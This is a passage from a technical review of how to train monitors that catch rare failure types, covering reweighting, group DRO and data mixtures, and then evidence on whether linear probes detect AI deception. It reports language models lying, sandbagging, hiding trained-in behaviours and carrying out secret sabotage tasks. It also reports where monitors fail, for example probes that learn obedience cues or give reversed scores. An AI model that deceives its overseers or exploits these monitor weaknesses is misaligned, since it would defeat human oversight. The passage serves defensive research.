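| Common failures | 1 − α | (4, 4) |
| Rare failures | α | (−4, 2) |
| Common harmless cases | 1 − α | (−4, −4) |
| Rare harmless cases | α | (4, −2) |

Both measurements indicate the correct class in the common groups, but in the rare groups the first indicates the wrong class and only the second is reliable. As α approaches zero, ordinary training learns the rule "failure if x₁ + x₂ is above zero", which gets both rare groups wrong. Accuracy on them falls towards zero in proportion to α. A detector trained to do as well as possible on its worst group instead uses the rule "failure if 4x₂ − x₁ is above zero", and its accuracy on every group approaches 100%.

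The result concerns the expected loss over the whole population, so collecting more data in the same proportions would not change it. It assumes a linear detector that minimises logistic loss, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with a fixed limit on the length of its weight vector. It also assumes that each group follows a normal distribution with standard deviation α, so the groups become more compact as the rare ones become rarer.

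Sohoni and colleagues describe this limit as a simplification, but the result depends heavily on it. With longer weights, the loss on the common groups becomes tiny, and the remaining errors on the rare groups dominate the average. By a calculation from the four centres, ordinary training with a length limit of 1 misclassifies the rare groups when their share is below about 0.4%. With a limit of 2, their share has to be below about 0.002%. The example proves that minimising average loss can produce a model that misclassifies an entire rare group, but it does not show that a typical monitor will do so.

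### Why reweighting can have little effect

The obvious correction is to give rare examples more weight in the loss. If each type's weight is the inverse of its share, one type C failure counts as much as 90 type A failures. The table above shows that when the detector can't avoid every error, this weighting can help or hurt a great deal.

A large neural network may be able to fit its training data without any errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with 5,000 of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the classifications early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had any clear relation to the share of test images that a network classified as dogs.

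The reason is that a weighted sum of losses approaches zero whenever every individual loss does, whatever the weights are. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making its scores more extreme. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a linear classifier in this situation gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so counting one of them 90 times does not move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that, for linear models, the weights can still change how quickly training approaches this boundary. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and also found a strong early effect that faded.

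How much reweighting affects a monitor depends on the monitor's type and training. A linear probe with far more training examples than measurements usually cannot fit every example, so reweighting will change it. A guardrail model can memorise its training set, but its developers may stop training long before reweighting loses its effect. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton found that its classifications took more than 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights.

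They also found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in the network, restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. Removing examples of one class from the training set clearly changed the classifications, and weighting the loss afterwards did not undo the change. This suggests that a developer with an overwhelming number of type A failures could try training on fewer of them.

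### Training for the worst group

Reweighting requires the developer to choose the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over detectors: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on g)

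Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an efficient way of doing this. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
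3. Update the network on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

For a monitor, the groups could be harmless cases and failures of types A, B and C. The developer needs type labels for the training data, but not for the inputs the finished monitor checks.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Waterbirds, a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and the hardest images show water birds on land or land birds on water. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" can mislead the network into predicting a contradiction.

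With the usual training settings, group DRO did little on two of the tasks. Accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% on CelebA with or without it, and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. The networks already classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, though they often misclassified new ones, so there was almost no training loss left to redistribute.

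Group DRO worked much better when the researchers prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger L2 penalty or by stopping early. With the strong penalty, accuracy on CelebA's worst group was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO. The penalty forced the network to give up some training examples, and ordinary training gave up the rare ones. The following results come from a search for the best settings for each method:

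| Task | Smallest group in training data | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighting | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The smallest groups make up around 1% of the data, as type C does. Group DRO reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training. Reweighting came close to group DRO on the two image tasks but did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others.

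Waterbirds also shows that 56 examples can be enough. The networks had already learned general visual features from other images, so they did not have to learn what a bird looks like from those 56. A monitor built on a language model has a similar advantage over the probe in 4,000 dimensions.

Group DRO keeps increasing the weight of a failure type whose loss stays high, even if training cannot lower that loss. Training cannot lower it when the inputs contain no signal for the type or many of its labels are wrong. Developers should therefore check for undetectable types and disputed labels before using Group DRO.

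### GEORGE: group training without type labels

Many collections of failures lack type labels. Sohoni and colleagues proposed a method called GEORGE that estimates the groups first:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the broad labels, such as "failure" and "harmless".
2. Take the activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer for each training example, and compress them to a few dimensions.
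3. Sort the examples within each broad class into clusters. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically and splits them further to look for small groups that the first attempt missed.
4. Train a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as the groups.

A classifier often separates subgroups internally even though nobody labelled them, and the method relies on this. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a difference in accuracy between subgroups makes this separation more likely. If a classifier gets most of one subgroup right and most of another wrong, the two must lie in partly different places relative to its decision boundary.

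They compared GEORGE with ordinary training and with group DRO using the true subgroup labels. U-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the classifier has to separate 0–4 from 5–9, after the researchers removed 95% of the eights. The figures are accuracies on the worst subgroup:

| Task | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
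| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |

GEORGE helped on all three tasks, but on two of them it helped much less than true labels did. Its clusters were often poor. On CelebA, the cluster that best matched blond men contained 90% of them, but only 13% of its images showed blond men. Clustering features from a separate, general-purpose image model instead raised accuracy on CelebA's worst subgroup to 86.0%, but made results worse on Waterbirds. On a fourth task, recognising malignant skin lesions, GEORGE made little difference.

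Sohoni and colleagues also prove that GEORGE approaches the best achievable worst-group loss about as fast as training with true labels does, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that each subgroup follows its own normal distribution in a feature space the method can access. One error bound in the proof divides by the smallest subgroup's share of the data, so the guarantee is weakest for the rarest types.

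Mislabelled examples can also form a cluster with high loss. In the researchers' experiments, GEORGE worked despite wrong labels only when each broad class contained fewer of them than members of its smallest subgroup. If type C makes up 1% of failures, a 2% labelling error rate would exceed this limit. The language-model labels used to train Iris Content Guard differed from the human majority's far more than 2% of the time. A developer with labels of that quality would probably do better to pay people to label the types.

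### When pooled data help a rare type

Changing the training method is one option, and changing the data is another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on a group g as

error on g ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own data can reduce, and the second is error that data from any group can reduce. The last term, δ, is error that no amount of data can remove. The values of σ, τ and δ can differ between groups, and p and q determine how quickly error falls as data is added.

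If each group has a separate model, that model learns only from the group's own data, so n doesn't matter. If the groups do not differ in any way that matters for the task, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters. Rolf and colleagues also work out a case in between, in which two groups share d weights in a linear model but each has its own constant. Estimating a group's constant adds an error of about 1/n_g, and estimating the shared weights adds an error on the order of d/n. With 100 weights, ten examples from the rare group and 1,000 in total, both terms are around 0.1. A separate model for the rare group would have to estimate 101 numbers from ten examples.

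The researchers fitted the formula to five datasets. One task was to decide whether the subject of a picture moves by air or by land, and the pictures came from two groups, animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The fitted τ was practically zero for both groups, so training on pictures of vehicles barely helped the model classify animals. For animals, p was 0.47, which means that ten times as many animal pictures would cut the reducible error by about two-thirds. When the task was to predict ratings from reviews of history and fantasy books, the total number of reviews mattered too, presumably because readers of both genres use many of the same words for praise and criticism.

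The formula implies that a developer should overrepresent rare types even if the only goal is good average performance, because the first examples of a type reduce error much more than later ones. If γ_g is a group's share of real cases, its best share of the training data is proportional to (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)). Suppose types A, B and C make up 90%, 9% and 1% of real cases and have equal σ. With p = 1, the best training mixture is about 70% A, 22% B and 7% C. With p = 0.5, C's share would be about 4%.

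These percentages are only a rough guide, because estimates of the formula's values are unstable. Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of book reviews to calculate the best mixture for a set of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

The formula also assumes that data from other groups never does harm, but the same paper contains a counterexample. Of the 16,965 skin-lesion images in a training set, 7,401 came from a single study called SONIC, and all of those were benign. Leaving them out raised AUROC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. Sohoni and colleagues found that the SONIC images contain brightly coloured patches, which make them easy to recognise as benign. A classifier may therefore have learned to look for patches, although the change in the proportion of malignant images could also explain part of the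 difference. Developers of monitors can make the same mistake by adding a large set of harmless conversations with a distinctive format.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer a way to predict which groups need their own data. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%, repeating this for many subgroups in coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments labelled as toxic or not. For some subgroups the share made no difference. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source.

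Neither a subgroup's rarity in the original training data nor its poor initial accuracy reliably predicted whether more examples would help. The best predictor was how far apart the subgroups lay in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The researchers compared examples with the same label and measured this separation by total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They also proved that if this distance is at most ε, changing the mixture can alter a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The proof assumes that the model's activations for each input stay fixed during retraining, but the correlation also appeared when they trained whole networks.

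The Gaussian example fits this pattern. The distance between types A and C is 0.995 when they raise different measurements, and 0 when they raise the same one by the same amount. Alloula and colleagues did not study failure types, and most of the effects they found were modest. For two large X-ray models, balancing the data by viewing angle or imaging procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

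A developer could measure the distance between type C and the other failures before deciding whether to collect more of type C. But small samples tend to make estimates of this distance too high, and Alloula and colleagues had doubts even about a group of 60 images. With only ten type C failures, the measurement could show a wide separation even if the types share a direction.

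## Is deception one thing to detect? Evidence from probes

A model can deceive people by stating something false, leaving out a fact they need, deliberately doing badly on a test, or denying that it sabotaged a task. If all of these shift the model's activations in similar directions, a pooled linear probe can catch the rare kinds along with the common ones. Otherwise, it mostly misses the rare kinds, as in the difference-of-means example.

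Researchers usually look for a common signal by training a detector on one kind of deception and testing it on others. Many of these detectors have done poorly on the kinds they weren't trained on. But probes trained on a much larger dataset, published in October 2026, detect sabotage very well.

### Training a probe with pairs of instructions

A probe needs labelled examples of deception, and it is hard to prove that a model was deceiving anyone on a particular occasion. An instruction-pair probe avoids this problem by using the model's instructions as the labels. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained such probes as follows:

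1. Choose a factual statement, such as a sentence about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Drop the last five tokens, leaving something like "The blue whale is the", so that the reply stops before it becomes true or false.
4. Record the model's activations at the remaining tokens in one layer.
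5. Repeat this for about 200 statements, and train a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received.

The replies are identical in both conversations, so the probe can only learn the effect of the instruction. To score a new reply, the probe averages over the reply's tokens, again excluding the last five.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested simple probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, they reported that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of one score per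 reply, as the paper described. With the threshold set as described, recall fell to 73.2%.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues suspected that a single pair of instructions could not cover every kind of deception. They took 16 kinds from a 1991 book on human performance, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery, and had a language model write a pair of instructions for each. For concealment, the honest instruction is to be open about the basis for claims, and the dishonest one is to hide that basis or leave out relevant context.

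The choice of instructions affected the probes' performance more than anything else the researchers varied. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, it explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the subject of the lie. But these percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried dozens of instruction pairs and only three layers on Gemma.

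They then tested the probes on ten sets of replies that Gemma had written itself. Five sets came from MASK, a benchmark that gives models reasons to contradict what they know. A generic probe, trained with the honest-person and deceptive-person instructions, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the typed probes separately for each test set gave a mean of 0.797. The improvement varied greatly between sets:

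| Test set | Generic probe | Best typed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Doubling down on such lies (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The first row accounts for 30% of the improvement in the mean. The generic probe's AUROC there is below 0.5, so it usually gave lies lower scores than honest replies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may react when the model tells the truth in a role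 that calls for a lie.

The activations do contain enough information to detect nearly all of this deception. When the researchers trained a separate probe on 80% of each test set and tested it on the other 20%, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. These probes resemble matched detectors, but they may have relied on features peculiar to one set, such as the wording of its scenarios. The generic probe had never trained on any of the sets, so its low scores show poor transfer to types missing from its training data, not a blind spot for a type it has trained on.

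### How much the best typed probe proves

The figure of 0.797 overestimates what an operator could achieve, because the researchers chose the winning probe for each set after seeing the results on that set. One set had only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. An AUROC of 0.7 measured on so few replies has a standard error of about 0.07, so the best of 16 probes may lead partly by luck. The comparison also favors the typed probes, because the researchers chose among them using results from all ten test sets but chose the best single probe using only 150 examples from three of those sets.

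But luck doesn't explain everything. The typed probe that did best on one half of a test set also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and it came in the top three 67% of the time. The choice was very stable on some test sets but much less so on the set of repeated lies. To choose a probe this way, an operator would still need labelled examples from the situation to be monitored.

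A fairer test is to choose each probe by the kind of deception it was trained on, before seeing any results. The researchers created a new test set for each of the 16 kinds by giving Gemma newly worded instructions to practise that kind of deception or avoid it. The matched probe was among the best three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the generic probe in 12. Its AUROC was around 0.99 on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, but many other probes also did well on those sets, so part of what they detected must be common to several kinds. This test also favours the matched probe, because its training and test data both came from instructions describing the same behaviour.

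The probes' scores suggest that there are fewer than 16 separate signals. Natarajan and colleagues calculated how strongly the scores of each pair of probes correlated across all the test replies, then grouped similar probes:

| Group | Kinds of deception | Average correlation within group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, lying under pressure | 0.53 |
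| 3 | Backstabbing, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit (inventing sources) | – |

Seven control probes, for harmless behaviours such as joking and role-play, formed a fifth group of their own.

The earlier formula for probes at an angle gives a rough idea of recall at these correlations. If the activations behaved like the independent measurements in that example, a correlation of 0.85 would correspond to an angle of 32 degrees, and a probe for one kind would catch about 86% of another at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a correlation of 0.53, the angle would be 58 degrees and recall about 42%. Real activations are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show why even kinds in the same group might need separate probes.

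None of this tests pooling directly, because every probe was trained on a single pair of instructions rather than a mixture of all 16. The probe with an AUROC of 0.721 used the best of many narrow or general instructions, and a pooled probe might have done better or worse. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data from Natarajan's team in their own version of an instruction-pair probe. Its median balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest replies left unflagged, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. This is little evidence that variety helps, but they measured accuracy on prompted lies as a whole, not on each type.

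### Moving from one kind of lie to another

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. It covers six scenarios and classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the world or the model itself. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), the Liars' Bench results show that detectors which work in one setting often fail in another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Cooney and colleagues report that two established methods, one of them the probe from Goldowsky-Dill's team, were close to chance in many Liars' Bench settings.

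Moustafa and colleagues used four test sets from Liars' Bench to study the question further. They trained linear probes on direct false statements, using activations from an early and a later layer of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For comparison, they also trained a probe within each test set, which read the model's activations after a follow-up question asking whether its last response was deceptive:

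| Kind of lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is worse than chance. Reversing the scores would give 0.87, but an operator would need labelled examples to know when to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues see the same reversal in the original Liars' Bench results, where another model had an AUROC of 0.12. This looks like the earlier case in which two types need opposite weights, but there may be a simpler reason. A model that denies having hazardous knowledge sounds much like one politely refusing a request, and a probe may have learned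 to associate that tone with honesty.

The same study also comes close to testing pooling. The researchers took 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 conversations with fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They compared probes trained on each of these kinds, on all three together, and on none of them. Training on all three was not the best choice for any of the four test sets at either layer. It gave the lowest average AUROC at the early layer and one of the lowest at the later layer.

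This is weak evidence against mixing types. If all five training sets had been equally good and the eight comparisons independent, the mixture would have won none of them about 17% of the time. The researchers did no significance tests and used only a linear probe for this comparison. Their test sets also contained other kinds of lies, so the study doesn't show whether the mixture made the probe worse at detecting fabrications, omissions or exaggerations themselves.

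More flexible probes did not solve the transfer problem in their other experiments. A probe that could combine pairs of activations averaged an AUROC of 0.42 across the four sets and two layers, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary linear probe. With little training data, the added flexibility may just help a probe learn the quirks of its examples.

### Detectors that train on half the kinds

Fine-tuned language models have a similar weakness. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the research programme MATS, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings and eight model families. The lies included contradicting known facts, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, giving false reasons for an answer, and sandbagging (hiding an ability or deliberately underperforming).

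The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half the kinds of lies and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the training kinds but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others. Combining more datasets did not improve performance on new kinds. Detectors trained on other lies almost never identified sandbagging. One exception was a detector trained on models that denied being able to work with ASCII art, which also identified deliberate mistakes at chess. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories did.

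The score of 0.95 supports pooling, since it suggests that one detector can learn several kinds of lies at once if its training data include them all. But the training data had thousands of examples, split equally between lies and truthful replies, so the result is weak evidence about a kind of lie with only ten examples. The score is also an average, so the detector could have done worse on one kind.

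Part of the failure may come from the labels. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the full background to each case, it changed about a quarter of the original labels, including 46% of those in a category about models favouring their own earlier statements. A model may also lack access to the reason for its answer. For example, a star next to an option might influence its choice, but it might give a plausible explanation that doesn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may be inventing an explanation without concealing anything, in which case there may be no trace of deception to find.

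A general detector can work well without fine-tuning if the model is capable enough. Given simple instructions, Qwen3-235B recognised its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. However, some of the lies were easy to identify from the text because the conversation included an instruction to lie.

### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found that detection can depend on how a model came to lie as well as on the kind of lie. They first tested detectors on 31 models, using 64 different instructions to lie and 64 to be honest. All the detectors did better on more capable models.

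They then created 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Each had a hidden behaviour, such as favouring itself in comparisons with other models, and denied it when asked. The researchers kept only those denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behaviour. The table gives median balanced accuracy for lies that came from instructions and lies that came from training:

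| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of this decline comes from the threshold. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers. The researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chats, and few of the new lies scored high enough to pass it. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for different kinds of deception, even if one probe produces all the scores.

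To find out whether the training or the behaviour caused the problem, the researchers instructed ordinary models to hide that they knew the user's gender, as one pair of the model organisms had been trained to do. The instruction-pair probe still did poorly. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the training probably caused its decline on the model organisms. Two probes can therefore fail on the same lies for different reasons, and sorting lies by subject would help only the instruction-pair probe.

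A language model that judged the written reasoning did best on the trained liars, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so this judge had an advantage.

### Signals that merely accompany lying

Probes may appear to find several directions for deception because of flaws in their training data. In ordinary conversations, the truthful answer is usually also the likely one and the one that follows the model's instructions. A probe can learn any of these features and appear to detect lies. Its accuracy then falls in settings where the features no longer occur together, even if the model still represents lies in the same way.

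von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this problem with 8,916 replies from three models. Some replies came from an ordinary assistant and others from a model playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted a false statement as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant would say.

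On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 when honest replies came after the ordinary assistant's instructions and false ones came after the character's. A probe could reach these scores by recognising the instructions. When the researchers placed both kinds of reply after the same character instructions, the AUROC of the instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill's team fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the "did you lie?" probe from Cooney's team fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

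In another test, the correct answer violated a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Nearly all the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The one exception scored 0.956, but it failed or gave reversed results elsewhere. Most probes had therefore learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. That would also explain why Natarajan's generic probe flagged the truthful Boeing spokesperson, who had been told to protect the company's reputation.

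The researchers trained a new linear probe on true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols. They added questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so being honest no longer always meant following instructions. The probe had AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.976 in the two tests with characters. It also separated true from false answers perfectly when truth conflicted with likelihood, a character's beliefs or instructions.

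One linear probe can therefore handle much more variety than the earlier failures suggested. But all these tests used false factual statements, and the researchers designed the training data with the same conflicts in mind. They also think other misleading features remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests of conflicting features, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false replies followed the same character instructions.

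### FIBS: one target and much more data

The strongest evidence for a single deception probe comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduces Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. The transcripts fall into 28 families that differ in subject or format, and the researchers describe the dataset as the largest and most varied of its kind.

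Before collecting the data, the researchers narrowed their probes' target to knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They do not try to detect an intention to deceive, or statements that are misleading but true. In most training examples, the evidence against the statement appears earlier in the conversation, so anyone can check the label without guessing what the model believes. The researchers estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

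About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" An assistant that lied either admits or denies it, and one that told the truth either confirms that or falsely claims to have lied. Including all four combinations prevents a probe from treating every "yes", or every answer that follows a lie, as false. Most of the other transcripts come from settings that encourage lying, such as deception games, pressure from a user or disreputable characters, and include both honest replies and lies.

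The researchers trained four designs of probe, all using activations from six layers:

- One design averages the scores of separate linear probes for each layer.
- Another replaces each linear probe with a small neural network.
- A third combines the layers and measures both the average activations and how they vary together across tokens.
- The most flexible is a small transformer that can relate any of the tokens and layers it reads to one another.

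To test for sabotage, the researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the answers "Yes" and "No" with the probe and used the difference between the two as the alarm score. If the agent had been carrying out the secret task, "No" would be a lie whatever form the sabotage took, so the probe doesn't need to recognise each form.

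The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of sabotage tests and 98.0% on another. The strongest monitors that read the agents' actions but not their private reasoning had 97.7% and 97.6%. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model in the study, the share of steps flagged from the start of the secret task onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one probe than for a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

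More flexible probe designs did better on some models. When Kimi K3 was the agent, the two designs that combine layers and tokens had AUROCs of 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the small neural networks and 0.89 for the linear probes. On the other larger models, the AUROCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of each other, so a linear probe must be able to separate sabotage denials fairly easily there.

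### More transcripts or more families

More training data kept improving the results. The researchers trained probes on samples ranging from 3,000 transcripts to the full training set of 152,980. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised AUROC for all four probe designs on all three of the largest models, although only nine of these 12 gains were clearly distinguishable from chance. Most of the gains were 0.01 or less, but the small neural networks improved by 0.175 on Kimi K3.

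Adding families without adding transcripts had much less effect. The researchers trained 640 probes on the largest Qwen model, varying the number of families at each training size and using ten random orders of the families. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear improvement from more families and one showed a slight decline. Nearly all the improvements were at 6,000 transcripts, and most of those came from moving beyond a single family. At 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 changed average AUROC by at most 0.005.

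This suggests that probes trained on different families learn something similar, as they would if false statements left a common trace. But the researchers measured the effect only on sabotage. A probe trained on one family might detect sabotage denials as well as a pooled probe while missing falsehoods in the other 27 families. A pooled probe might also be worse than a typed probe on some of those families, but the researchers did not compare the two.

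The training data were also far more balanced than the mixture of types A, B and C. The researchers capped each family at 8,000 transcripts. In the training set used for these comparisons, the largest family had about five times as many transcripts as the smallest, whereas type A has 90 times as many failures as type C. The smallest family made up 0.9% of the training data, a share similar to type C's, but it contained about 700 falsehoods. The success of FIBS therefore doesn't show that pooling works when a type has only ten examples.

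Results on hidden goals were more uneven. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of the UK institute's model organisms and one of their own. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 63% on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. The researchers present evidence that the last model did not always believe it had the behaviour it denied. The probes' median AUROC was 91%, but their median recall at a 2% false-alarm rate was only 40%. The model's own preference between admitting and denying the behaviour worked about as well as the probes.

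### What would reconcile the results

The two main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect a probe:

| | Natarajan and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Deception, including evasion and concealment | Statements the model believes to be false |
| Training data for a probe | About 200 statements with one pair of instructions | Up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 families |
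| What the probe usually reads | The reply itself | An answer to a question about the reply or action |
| Design | Linear, one layer | Four designs, six layers |
| Model | Gemma 2 9B | Nine models, most of them much newer and larger |

Both sets of results could be correct if false statements share a pattern in the model's activations that omissions and evasions lack. A probe could then catch a saboteur's false denial but miss a reply that misleads the user without saying anything false. Asking the model a follow-up question might let the same probe detect omissions, if the model recognises them as dishonest when asked.

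Another possibility is that most kinds of deception share a signal, but probes trained on small datasets learn obedience, role-play and other misleading features instead. The probe from von Klinski's team supports this explanation for factual lies, because a few well-chosen examples made a linear probe far more reliable. Larger and more varied datasets could have a similar effect. The improvement on Kimi K3 suggests that some models also need a probe that can learn more than one direction.

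An experiment could separate these explanations by training pooled and typed probes on the same model with the same transcripts. The transcripts would include false statements, omissions, evasions and sabotage, and the probes would read activations both during the reply and after a follow-up question. The researchers would compare recall on each type at the same false-alarm rate, first with equal numbers of each type and then with one type reduced to 1% of the failures.

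If a pooled linear probe matched the typed probes on every type in both mixtures, the types would share a usable direction. If only a flexible pooled probe matched them, the types would have separate directions that one monitor can still learn. If pooling worked with equal numbers but failed on the type that made up 1% of the mixture, the researchers could restore that type's examples without changing its weight in the loss, or raise its weight without adding examples. Either change would show whether the probe failed because it had too few examples of that type or because those examples had too little weight in the average loss.

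## Content moderation and jailbreak classifiers: gaps by subject and by attack

Content moderation classifiers check text against a safety policy. Their developers usually sort harmful requests by subject, such as self-harm, weapons or fraud. A user can make any of these requests plainly or use a jailbreak, which disguises the request to get past a model's safety training. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read while working for someone else.

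A monitor can have the same recall on every subject and still miss most requests of one form. Current tests find large gaps in recall both between subjects and between forms of request, but some of these gaps come from disputed labels or from monitors whose policy never covered that type of request.

### Two ways to sort a request

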